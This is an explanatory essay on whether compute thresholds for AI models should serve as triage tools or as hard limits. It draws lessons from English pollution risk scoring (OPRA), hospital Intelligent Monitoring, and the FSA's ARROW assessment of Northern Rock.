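# Compute thresholds for AI: triage tools or limits on risk?

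## What a compute threshold is, and the difference between sorting and limiting

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, set in a law or policy, above which an AI model or its developer comes under extra legal duties. The count covers the operations used in training, when a model learns from data before anyone uses it. The European Union has a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California has one at 10^26. Some newer proposals would ban training above a certain size.

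Legislators worry that a capable model might help somebody break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so they use computation as a proxy, meaning something easier to measure that tends to go along with the danger. Inspectors of factories, hospitals and banks have used proxies for decades. How well a proxy works depends a great deal on what the regulator does with the number.

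### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP count the total operations performed and are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed at which engineers rate chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 AI chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

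For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total for a whole training run:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters in use (the values inside the model that training sets), and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains the 6. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same text several times, D includes its tokens each time.

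For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. Training the model would take about 63,000 A100 chips a week at top speed. In practice it would take two or three times as long, because large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of the hardware's theoretical maximum, according to *Estimation* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The rule holds up well where it can be checked. For Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the table *Compute-intensive models* uses the rule to get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Meta published.

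The words "in use" matter because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of parameters. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, since idle ones perform no operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line. Using all 1.6 trillion by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is over both the EU's line and California's.

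There is also some argument about which operations belong in the total. The big run on general text, called pre-training, comes first. Developers then refine the model on narrower data and on practice tasks. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, partly because the later steps were so small when they wrote: usually around 1 percent of pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also report that refinements of this kind can raise a model's abilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, so a count that leaves them out can miss a good deal of what makes a model capable. (Including them would hardly help, if they really cost 1 percent.)

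The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This choice would determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds 10^25, because adding more than about 3 percent to its pre-training compute would put the total over that threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider whose true figure was 1.2 × 10^25 could in good faith report 9.3 × 10^24. Even this easy measure is therefore slightly imprecise near the threshold, though this hardly matters for a model ten times above or below it.

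### Where the lines came from

The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the federal government about any training they were doing or planning above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined replacements.

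President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), came out the following month. The main American threshold was therefore gone before any model known to have crossed it was released, although companies may well have reported runs that were still in progress. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), which contains no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers' participation is voluntary.

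Lawmakers chose compute mostly because the figure is available before the model exists. A developer planning a training run that will cost tens of millions of dollars has already worked out how many operations it needs, but nobody can test what a model can do until it has been built. Compute is also a single number, so a company's lawyers can tell whether a rule applies. Heim and Koessler add that a firm renting out chips can check the total from the hours used, without seeing the developer's code or data. They also point out that using more compute costs more money. At the prices they assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies.

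None of that is about danger. The rest depends on the claim that compute also tracks danger, which Heim and Koessler themselves call perhaps the most controversial.

### Two jobs for one number

A regulator can use a proxy for triage, much as an emergency nurse quickly decides whom the doctor should see first. The regulator uses the proxy to choose which cases to examine, then decides what to require based on what the examination finds. A regulator can also make the proxy a substantive limit. The proxy is then the rule itself, and an activity is allowed if it stays within the limit.

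A compute threshold used for triage and one used as a limit can look much alike on paper, but they work differently when compute turns out to be a poor guide to a particular model's risk. If a model is over the threshold and a careful examination finds it harmless, the extra duties should end under triage but remain under a limit. If a model under the threshold is found to be dangerous, a regulator doing triage can still turn its attention to that model, whereas under a limit the developer has obeyed the law and the rule gives no grounds for further action.

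Most of those who favour compute thresholds favour them for triage. Heim and Koessler want an "initial filter", followed by tests of what the model can do to determine which safeguards it needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position, as does *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which argues that compute is a less direct guide to risk than capability, itself an imperfect guide. Heim and Koessler also argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties based on it should be, which seems right. They allow exceptions. A developer might have to protect a very large model against theft from the start, before anyone has tested it, provided that it can relax security if the tests find nothing dangerous. They would also accept firmer duties where the threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies.

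In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 20 of the 200.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The four dangerous models below the threshold are misses, or false negatives. The 14 harmless models above it are false alarms, or false positives.

Consider an agency with enough staff to examine 20 models a year. If it chose them at random, it would expect to find one dangerous model, because 10 of the 200 models, or 5 percent, are dangerous. If it examines the 20 flagged models instead, it finds six, or 30 percent. A flagged model is therefore six times as likely to be dangerous as the average one. That is an excellent result from a number that takes almost no effort to obtain. The 14 false alarms do little harm, because their developers can continue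 their work after the examination.

If the same threshold is used as a limit, nobody may release a model above it. The proxy and the figures in the table are the same, but the rule now bans 14 harmless models along with six of the ten dangerous ones. The other four dangerous models can be sold legally.

Moving the threshold does not remove the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower threshold flags 60 models and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones. It misses only one dangerous model but flags 51 harmless ones. An agency doing triage might well accept that if it had the staff, but a limit set at the same threshold would ban 51 harmless models to stop nine dangerous ones.

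A limit based on a proxy can still be reasonable, and speed limits are an example. Some people drive safely at 90 miles an hour and others are dangerous at 30, yet most countries prefer a crude rule that everyone can follow and the police can enforce to judging case by case who was driving dangerously. Such a limit can be worth having when the proxy is close to the harm, when misses are tolerable or other rules deal with them, and when the people caught by mistake lose little. If a single miss could be a catastrophe, the four misses in the table are a very serious problem, but any of the six cases that a limit would have stopped could also have been a catastrophe, so a rough cap can still appeal to people who think the danger is extreme.

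### Risk-based supervision

Regulators had this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. Risk-based supervision means dividing a regulator's attention according to estimated risk, instead of inspecting everyone equally. The regulator usually multiplies how bad a failure would be (impact) by how likely it is (probability). Suppose a chemical works has a 2 percent chance of failing this year, and a failure would do 100 units of harm. Its score is 2. A workshop with a 20 percent chance of failing, where a failure would do 5 units of harm, scores 1. The inspector goes to the chemical works first, even though the workshop is ten times as likely to fail.

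Compute thresholds are a better indicator of impact than of probability. A large training run suggests a capable model that many people will use, and therefore a larger potential impact. Heim and Koessler point out that whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, and the operation count contains no information on either.

Britain is a good example of why regulators adopted this approach. According to the National Audit Office's *Regulatory quality* (2008), the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the businessman Philip Hampton in 2004 to review how regulators inspected and enforced, and Hampton's report of March 2005 urged them to become more risk-based. The aims included dealing better with persistent offenders and reducing the burden on business. The Chancellor, Gordon Brown, stressed the second aim, saying there would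 be "no inspection without justification" in remarks quoted in Accountancy Age's *Brown outlines new regulatory approach*. *Really Responsive Risk–Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes regulators in many countries adopting such strategies to manage their resources, in fields from food safety to pensions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found the uptake uneven.

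These two motives for sorting firms conflict somewhat. An agency that sorts to find more danger has good reason to spend a little time on low-scoring firms, if only to check the scores, while one that sorts to leave most firms alone has a reason not to. Taken literally, Brown's phrase would forbid a random visit to a low-scoring firm, because a low score doesn't justify it.

Regulators also face pressure from inside. An interviewee in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* observed that each division is likely to argue that its own area is high-risk in order to get staff, and that many small risks can add up to a large one over time. Still, no agency can inspect every firm. One that refuses to rank firms openly will end up ranking them by habit or by who complains loudest, which seems no better.

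### How proxies go wrong

The simplest problem is that the proxy was never closely tied to the harm. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in several steps. More compute correlates with lower loss (fewer errors when the model predicts text), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The first correlation is fairly strong, and the later ones are weaker. On some tasks larger models did worse than small ones, at least for a while, and some abilities appear with little warning as models grow.

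Slack also accumulates along a chain. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is high, and the errors at each link were unrelated to one another, the correlation from end to end would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. (The 0.8 is made up, and nobody has a good measurement of the last link.)

A proxy that starts out accurate can also become less so over time. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability developers get from a given amount of compute, keeps improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a level of performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

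DeepSeek, for example, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new model matches V4-Pro, a model from the same year, in knowledge, reasoning and coding when both are compared before refinement. V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what V4-Pro took.

Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper and budgets grow, so more models cross any fixed threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore produce more misses and more false alarms at the same time, and there will be good arguments for both raising and lowering it.

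Drift happens even when no one is trying to get round the rule, but some people do try. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A firm with a bad score can reduce the risk, or it can change what the score measures and leave the risk as it was. The second is gaming, whether or not it is legal.

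Heim and Koessler think compute is hard to game, and they have a point. A developer can have a capable model deliberately do badly on a benchmark without making it less capable, but cutting training compute produces a weaker model if nothing else changes. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold can, however, make training more efficient or exploit the rules for counting compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a provider that trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, need not count the compute that went into the large one. Developers also have ordinary reasons to distil, since small models are cheap to run, so an outsider would find it difficult to tell whether a developer was avoiding the threshold or saving money.

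How hard firms try to evade a compute threshold depends on what it is used for. Avoiding a report is barely worth the engineers' time, but a firm that would be barred from selling its product has reason to spend heavily on finding a way around the threshold. For this reason alone, I expect Goodhart's law to be a bigger problem for thresholds used as limits than for those used for sorting.

The last weakness, and the hardest to notice, is that a regulator examining only flagged models learns which were false alarms but not how many dangerous models it missed. In the invented example, its files would show 20 examinations and six dangerous models whether the other 180 models included no dangerous ones or 40. The agency might mistake six hits in 20 for proof that its threshold works.

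The remedy is to check some unflagged cases at random, which takes a lot of work. If the agency examined 18 of the 180, a tenth of them, it would have only about a one in three chance of finding any of the four dangerous models. Finding none in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that none were missed, though a sample of that size would almost certainly turn up at least one if there were 40. Such checks are less likely under a limit, because a developer below the line has already done what the law requires.

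### Four questions

These weaknesses suggest what to ask of any proxy that a regulator has used, whether it sorted factories or AI models:

1. How well did the measure find the dangerous cases? An answer needs both the misses and the false alarms, since a regulator can bring either down to zero by flagging everyone or no one.
2. Did anyone check the cases it passed over? If not, the number of misses is unknown, and a good record may only mean that nobody looked.
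3. How did firms respond? They may have reduced the risk, gamed the measure, or carried on as before.
4. Did the regulator use the measure to sort or to limit?

Answering the fourth question requires looking at how the rule is applied as well as what it says. An agency may intend a proxy only to start an inquiry but have too few staff to carry the inquiry out. Firms with good scores then go unexamined year after year, and the score becomes, in effect, the final decision about them.

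## Risk scores for polluting sites and hospitals in England

English regulators have given risk scores to factories that might pollute and to hospitals that might treat patients badly. In both schemes, inspectors were meant to spend most of their time at the sites with the worst scores. Researchers later compared the hospital scores with what inspectors found on site. For most purposes, choosing hospitals at random would have worked about as well. The documents that set out the pollution scheme report no such comparison.

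### How OPRA scored a site

The Environment Agency, which regulates polluting industry in England, scored sites with a scheme called OPRA, short for Operator and Pollution Risk Appraisal and later for Operational Risk Appraisal. According to its *Environmental Permitting Regulations Operational Risk Appraisal (Opra for EPR) version 3.91* (2017), the agency used the scores to plan its work, report on industry's performance and set fees.

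The Agency sorted activities into three tiers before it scored anything. Operators of the simplest ones only had to register, and they got no score. Those in the middle tier paid fixed fees, which the Agency could adjust if they broke the conditions of their permits. Only the most complicated sites, such as chemical works and large incinerators, went through the full scoring, which had five parts:

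- complexity, meaning what the site does and which hazardous materials it holds
- emissions and inputs, meaning how much it may release and how much waste it may take in
- location, including how close it is to homes, rivers and nature reserves
- operator performance, meaning its management systems and any recent enforcement action
- compliance rating, based on how often it broke its permit over a calendar year

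Each part produced one or more letters, from A for sites that needed the least attention to E for those that needed the most. The compliance rating went down to F. Roughly, the first three parts covered how bad a failure would be, and the last two covered how likely it was.

A poor letter meant more "regulatory effort", which could include site visits, checks on the operator's data and audits of its management. It also meant a higher fee. The first four parts set the fee for a permit application, and all five counted towards the annual fee.

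### Scoring an imaginary site

A hypothetical chemical works covers 20 hectares. Each year it makes 3,000 tonnes of pharmaceuticals and, in a separate plant, 1,500 tonnes of industrial alcohol.

The operator first looks up the band for each activity in a table in *Opra Scheme for Installations* (Environment Agency, 2017). Pharmaceutical production above 2,000 tonnes a year is in band D. Alcohol production is in band B below 2,000 tonnes and band C above it. If the site covers more than 50 hectares, the operator also has to move up a band, because larger sites generally emit more and take longer to inspect.

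For emissions, the operator calculates an index for each substance:

emission index = maximum annual quantity ÷ emission threshold

The Environment Agency's *How to complete an Opra for Installations spreadsheet* (2017) gives a worked example for nitrogen oxides, used here for the site's chimney. The chimney releases 8,000 cubic metres of gas an hour, day and night, for 50 weeks a year, a total of 67.2 million cubic metres. The permit allows 650 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre, so the site may emit up to 43.7 tonnes a year. Dividing that by the 10-tonne threshold gives an index of 4 after rounding. The calculation uses the permitted amount, so a site that emits half its limit normally gets the same index as one that emits all of it.

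If the other substances released to air add another 30, the total of 34 falls in band B, which runs from 10 to 99. Band C runs from 100 to 999, and each later band starts at ten times the score of the one before. This site could therefore double its emissions to air and stay in band B.

Suppose also that the waste water has an index of 240. That would be a C, but the water goes to a public sewer, so the spreadsheet divides the index by three. The result is 80, another B.

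The location rating depends on the answers to seven sets of questions. This site is 300 metres from a school, within 2 kilometres of a protected nature site and on top of an aquifer, but outside the flood plain. Those answers might give it a C in the spreadsheet.

The operator has good written procedures, but the Agency served it with an enforcement notice this year and gave it a formal caution two years ago. It loses 10 points on operator performance for these two actions together. We assume that this leaves it with a B.

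The compliance rating comes last, because it depends on what happens once the site is running. The Agency puts each permit breach into one of four categories, worth 60, 31, 4 and 0.1 points. This year the works had one breach in the second category and two in the third, so its 31 + 4 + 4 = 39 points put it in band D, which runs from just over 30 points to 60.

The spreadsheet then converts the letters into points and the points into a fee. If the basic annual fee is £10,000 (an invented figure), a D for compliance adds 25 percent, so the operator pays £12,500. With no breaches, it would have been in band A, received a 5 percent discount and paid £9,500. With 150 points or more, it would have been in band F and paid £30,000.

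### Risk, or the cost of inspection?

Several of these rules make more sense as a way of sharing out the Agency's costs than as an estimate of danger. For example, the Agency explained the division by three for sewers by saying that checking the sewage treatment system was not part of the site's permit, so the site took less of the Agency's time. The pollutants are the same whether or not they go to a sewer, although treatment may remove some of them.

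The Agency also based breach points on how much extra work each kind of breach usually caused. A breach in the worst category scored less than twice as much as one in the second-worst, a figure the Agency set after allowing for the costs it could recover by prosecuting. A site with ten identical production lines could count them as three.

This is sensible for a fee that pays for inspectors' time, but less helpful to an inspector who wants to know where a tank is likely to burst. The Agency used one set of letters for both purposes, and where the two conflicted, it seems to have given priority to setting the fee.

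It is therefore hard to say how well the letter bands reflected which sites polluted most. The scheme documents explain in detail how to calculate a score but give no figures on whether sites in band E went on to cause more pollution than those in band A. They also describe no programme of visits to low-scoring sites to check their scores.

### Why the Agency replaced it

The scheme's outline barely changed in its last decade. The Environment Agency's *Environmental Permitting Regulations Operational Risk Appraisal Scheme (Opra for EPR)* (2010) lists the same three purposes, three tiers and five parts as the 2017 version. The most obvious difference is that operators could download the spreadsheet in 2010 but had to phone for it in 2017. The 2017 location score still relied on river-quality grades from 2009, the last year available, because regulators had since changed how they classified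 rivers.

The Agency dropped OPRA mainly because it was complicated. In *Setting our charges*, part of a consultation on new fees from April 2018, it admitted that operators needed some skill, or help from its staff, to work out the right application fee. It proposed replacing the more than 3,000 different charges under the old systems with about 250 annual charges and 275 application charges. The Agency's *The model for the EPR charging scheme* adds that businesses would save time because they would no longer have to draw up a profile for each site and check it every year. Under the new model, location would affect the application fee but not the annual one. The Agency withdrew the main OPRA document on 1 March 2019.

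These reasons concern paperwork. If the agency had compared its scores with later pollution, it might have kept OPRA despite the paperwork, or dropped it much sooner.

The Agency replaced its detailed scoring of hazards with broad permit categories. The main graded part of the scheme that it kept was the compliance bands, which recorded what had gone wrong at a site. In *Permit Compliance* it proposed to keep the bands as an interim measure, since sites with poor records cost more to regulate. Wales, which has its own regulator, kept the whole scheme for longer and made the penalties harsher. Under Natural Resources Wales' *Environmental Permitting Charging Scheme 2021/22* (2021), a waste site in band F paid five times the basic fee.

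### Room for gaming

Operators filled in the OPRA spreadsheet themselves, and the Agency pointed out in its guide that saving a copy would let them "model different scenarios". An operator could see, for example, how much it would save by improving its management systems. Such a fee is partly meant to encourage these improvements, and better staff training is still an improvement when a firm does it to save money.

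Other ways to improve a score did less for the environment. Waste sent to a contractor counted for a third or a tenth as much as the same waste in the operator's own landfill, again because the Agency regulated the contractor separately. Operators left out any substance whose maximum possible emissions were below its threshold, so ten substances at 90 percent of their thresholds added nothing to the score. Enforcement action at a company's other sites did not count either.

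The Agency also invited operators to discuss how an officer had classified a breach and, if they were still unhappy, to raise it with the officer's manager. Its guidance for officers, *Recording non compliance using the Compliance Classification Scheme*, covered merging several breaches into one and suspending breaches already on record. There are good reasons for both, but an operator in a high band could also argue for them.

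The Agency had some safeguards against operators manipulating their scores. Officers were likely to check on their first visit that the management systems an operator had claimed existed. If they didn't, the Agency changed the score and recorded a breach. A company that bought a site normally inherited its compliance rating unless there was strong evidence that the new operator was very different from the old one.

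The scheme documents show ways operators could have improved their scores without reducing their risks, but report no cases of anyone doing so. For a site like the imaginary one, moving from a D to a B for compliance would save £2,500 a year, which might pay for a few days of a consultant's time. The incentive was strongest in band F, where the fee tripled.

### Intelligent Monitoring

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England. In the mid-2010s it had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers at nearly 50,000 locations. The government was reportedly considering budget cuts of up to 40 percent for health inspectorates, and it already required all regulators to target inspections by risk.

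In 2013 the CQC introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a system for scoring NHS hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. The management consultants McKinsey had developed it. According to *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016), the system used about 150 indicators for each trust, including death rates, waiting times, surveys of patients and staff, reports from whistle-blowers and the share of staff who had a flu vaccination.

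For each indicator a trust scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, mostly according to how far it was from the norm or from a target. The overall score was the total as a percentage of the worst possible total:

R = (sum of the indicator scores) ÷ (2 × number of indicators) × 100%

A trust with 150 indicators, of which nine show risk and three show elevated risk, would have 9 + 6 = 15 points out of a possible 300, so R would be 5 percent. The CQC had six bands, with band 1 for the highest risk. This trust would be in band 3, which ran from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. One more indicator at elevated risk would raise R to 5.7 percent and move the trust into band 2.

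Band 1 began at 7 percent, or 21 points out of 300, so a trust could be in the highest-risk band even if it scored no points on 129 of its 150 indicators. All the indicators had equal weight, so vaccinating too few staff against flu could add two points, the same as having too many deaths. A trust seeking a better band would have found it far easier to vaccinate its staff than to find out why patients were dying, though the researchers did not examine whether any trust reasoned this way.

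### What the inspectors found

At the same time the CQC began a new kind of inspection. Large teams of specialists visited each trust and asked whether its services were safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. The CQC then rated the trust Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate.

Griffiths and colleagues studied all 103 inspections that the CQC had completed and published by the end of September 2015. The inspections covered 90 trusts, 55 percent of the total in England. The researchers paired each rating with the trust's last risk score before the visit. On average, that score was 77 days old.

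They used the raw scores rather than the bands that the CQC published, because the CQC had overridden some bands by hand. It put any trust in "special measures", the regime for failing trusts, in the top band whatever its score, and it gave recently inspected trusts no band. These changes avoided awkward contradictions on the CQC's website, but testing the published bands would have made the system look better than it was, because some of them reflected what regulators already knew.

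The researchers' main comparison treats bands 1 to 3 as high risk and bands 4 to 6 as low risk, as the CQC did. "Poor" means a rating of Requires improvement or Inadequate.

| | Poor | Good or Outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Low risk | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 82 | 21 | 103 |

The system was right 49 times out of 103 (47.6 percent), with 43 misses and 11 false alarms. The article swaps the labels for the two errors at one point, but these figures follow its definitions.

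Inspectors gave a poor rating to 78 percent of the trusts that the system had marked as high risk and 81 percent of those it had marked as low risk. If the CQC had picked 50 of these inspections at random, it could have expected about 40 poor ratings, compared with 39 among 50 picked by risk score.

Griffiths and colleagues tried every other cut-off between the six bands to separate high from low risk, and none produced a statistically significant result. When they tested the exact score, a randomly chosen poorly performing trust had a higher score than a randomly chosen well performing one about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The median score was higher among trusts rated Good (4.74 percent) than among those rated Requires improvement (3.85 percent).

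The scores did a little better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated six of the 27 trusts in band 1 Inadequate (22 percent), compared with seven of the other 76 (9 percent). Choosing 27 trusts at random would have found three or four. The improvement is uncertain, however, because the result was significant only at the 10 percent level and came from the most favourable of the cut-offs the researchers tried. Even with this cut-off, the scores missed seven of the 13 Inadequate trusts. The researchers report an accuracy of 73 percent for this version, but calling every trust "not Inadequate" would have been right 87 percent of the time.

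No risk score could have helped the CQC much in finding poor trusts, because four in five inspections ended in a poor rating. Fifty visits chosen at random would have found about 40 poor trusts, and a perfect score would have found 50. Finding the trusts rated Inadequate was the more useful task, and the evidence there suggests some signal, though a weak one.

The study has other limits. Care can change in 77 days, and the CQC may have brought some visits forward because of tip-offs that the scores did not reflect. If the tip-offs about low-scoring trusts were right, the sample would contain more misses than a fair one. Accurate tip-offs about high-scoring trusts could have delayed visits that would have been false alarms, leaving too few of those in the sample. The researchers could not tell whether either had happened.

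The scores didn't show where inspectors would find problems, which is what the CQC wanted them to do. The inspectors may have been wrong. Griffiths and colleagues accept that ratings can be unreliable, and that the statistics and inspections may measure different things. Most of the data covered whole trusts, for example, while inspectors can walk into a single bad ward. These points matter less for judging the scores as a sorting tool than for judging them as a measure of quality of care.

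### What the Commission changed

The CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a new system called Insight. *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, and *Improving big data to identify failing hospitals*, from King's College London, both present this as a response to the study. Both organisations have an interest in showing that their research mattered, but the CQC also referred to the paper in a statement to a parliamentary committee. It told the committee that it had done an "extensive evaluation internally" to find which indicators, alone or in combination, had the strongest relationship with ratings, and that the new model built on that evaluation.

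That is close to the first step the researchers had suggested, which was to have a computer search through past inspections for the combination of indicators that best predicted the results. It is sensible to try, because an earlier system run by the CQC's predecessor had shown early signs of success using hospital statistics.

With about 150 indicators and only 103 inspections, however, some combination of indicators will almost certainly fit the past results perfectly by chance. The only way to tell whether a pattern is real is to test the model on inspections that were not used to build it, including inspections of trusts it marks as low risk. The CQC's statement gives no figures from such a test.

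### Sites that score low

The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin argue in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* that ranking by risk is only part of a regulator's job. They say regulators also have to respond to how firms behave and think, to the institutions around them, to the way different rules and tools affect one another, to evidence on their own performance, and to change. A regulator must detect problems, choose a response, enforce it, assess whether it worked, and modify its approach if it did not. A risk score helps mostly with detection.

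They also warn that regulators who follow risk scores tend to neglect small risks, even when these add up to a large one. Suppose an agency oversees 20 high-scoring sites, each expected to cause 5 units of harm a year, and 4,000 low-scoring sites, each expected to cause 0.05. The high-scoring sites cause 100 units in total and the low-scoring sites cause 200. If the agency can make only 20 visits, it should still go to the high-scoring sites, because each of those visits deals with a hundred times as much harm. But if it always does this, it will never visit the sites that cause two thirds of the harm.

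No agency can afford 4,000 visits, so cheaper tools may be a better answer, such as standard rules, advice to a whole industry or a small chance of a surprise inspection.

A site can also score low either because little on it could do harm, or because it handles dangerous chemicals but has excellent managers. The second kind of site can get worse quickly, for instance if a good manager leaves, and its old score won't help predict that.

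A low risk score may also persist because it leads to fewer inspections. Under OPRA, a breach counted only once the Agency had recorded it, and inspectors had fewer chances to find breaches at sites they rarely visited. Those sites were more likely to keep their A rating, and with it their discount and infrequent inspections. Operators' own monitoring reports would reveal some problems, but probably not the ones that a careless or dishonest operator failed to report.

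A few random visits to low-scoring sites can be enough to expose a bad risk score, as the hospital figures show. Of the 53 inspections in the low-risk group, 43 ended in a poor rating. If the CQC had carried out just five of these inspections, chosen at random, it would have expected to find about four poor trusts, and the chance of finding none was less than one in 10,000. That would have taken a few teams a week or two and shown that the scores were badly flawed.

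Rare failures take more random visits to find. Five visits would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the seven Inadequate trusts outside band 1, and 20 visits about a 90 percent chance.

Where a score works well, most random visits find nothing, and they take inspectors away from places that probably need them more. They also annoy well-run firms, which were promised fewer inspections as a reward for good behaviour. Without random visits, though, a regulator can't tell whether its other visits are going to the right places.

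Because poor ratings are so common, Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust in turn, or to choose trusts at random, which would signal to managers that every hospital matters. They cite an earlier article by Bevan and Hood, subtitled "too much predictability in the name of transparency weakens control". A trust that can look up its own band, and knows that only the top bands get visits, can tell when it is safe to relax. With fewer inspectors, the gaps between visits would grow, but the researchers think this might still be better than leaving bad care undetected for even longer at trusts with low scores.

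### Why the hospital scores could fail a test

The CQC had promised to inspect and rate every trust by July 2016, whatever its score, to have a baseline for the future. It took some account of the scores in its timetable, especially at the start, when it gave some priority to high-risk trusts. But it also considered when expert inspectors were available and how long ago the last visit was. As a result, 53 of the 103 inspections took place when the trust's score put it in the low-risk half.

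After the baseline, the CQC planned to use its statistics to choose which trusts to inspect. If it had done so from the start and inspected only the high-risk half, it would have found poor care in 39 of 50 inspections. That 78 percent success rate would have looked like proof that the scores worked.

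## How Britain's bank supervisor scored Northern Rock before 2008

Anyone could check the formula behind the hospital scores. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, insurers and brokers until 2013, also used a formula, but half of it depended on its own staff's opinions. In September 2007 Northern Rock, one of the banks it had scored, suffered the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The inquiries that followed recorded in unusual detail how the FSA had assessed the bank and what it then did.

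A risk score is of no use to a regulator if it rates a dangerous firm as safe, or if it is accurate but nobody acts on it. The FSA's score for Northern Rock had two parts. One wrongly rated the bank as safe, and the FSA did not act on the other, which was accurate.

### Impact and probability

The FSA's framework was called ARROW, short for Advanced Risk Responsive Operating frameWork. The FSA launched it in January 2001 and used a revised version for assessments from March 2006 (Devine, *Arrow II*, 2006). The revised version multiplied impact by probability, as is usual (Professional Adviser, *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*).

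Impact meant the harm that a firm's failure or misconduct would do to the FSA's legal objectives, such as protecting consumers and maintaining confidence in the financial system. Losses to shareholders did not count in themselves. The FSA calculated impact mainly from figures that firms submitted, and a bank's impact depended mostly on its size. *A Practitioner's Guide to the FSA Handbook* explains that small firms might well be more likely to fail, but the damage would be limited.

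Probability was harder to assess. The FSA's handbook listed six sources of risk: the firm's strategy, the risks inherent in its business, its financial soundness, its customers and products, its internal controls, and its management and organisation. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a later report by the FCA and PRA, which replaced the FSA, describes how supervisors judged these. They began with the risks in the business itself, then considered how good the firm's controls and managers were. They also allowed for its capital, which absorbs losses, and its liquidity, meaning cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. The possible ratings were low, medium low, medium high and high.

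When a regulator calculates risk by multiplying harm by probability, a bad estimate of one makes the result wrong, however accurate the other is. Suppose a bank's failure would do 1,000 units of harm and its true chance of failing this year is 5 percent. Its risk is 50. If its managers impress the supervisors, who put the chance at 0.5 percent, the calculated risk is only 5. The bank now ranks behind an insurer with a risk of 8, based on 200 units of harm and a 4 percent chance of failure. The FSA's method was less mechanical than this. According to the handbook, staff combined the two assessments into "an overall judgment" of how much priority a firm deserved.

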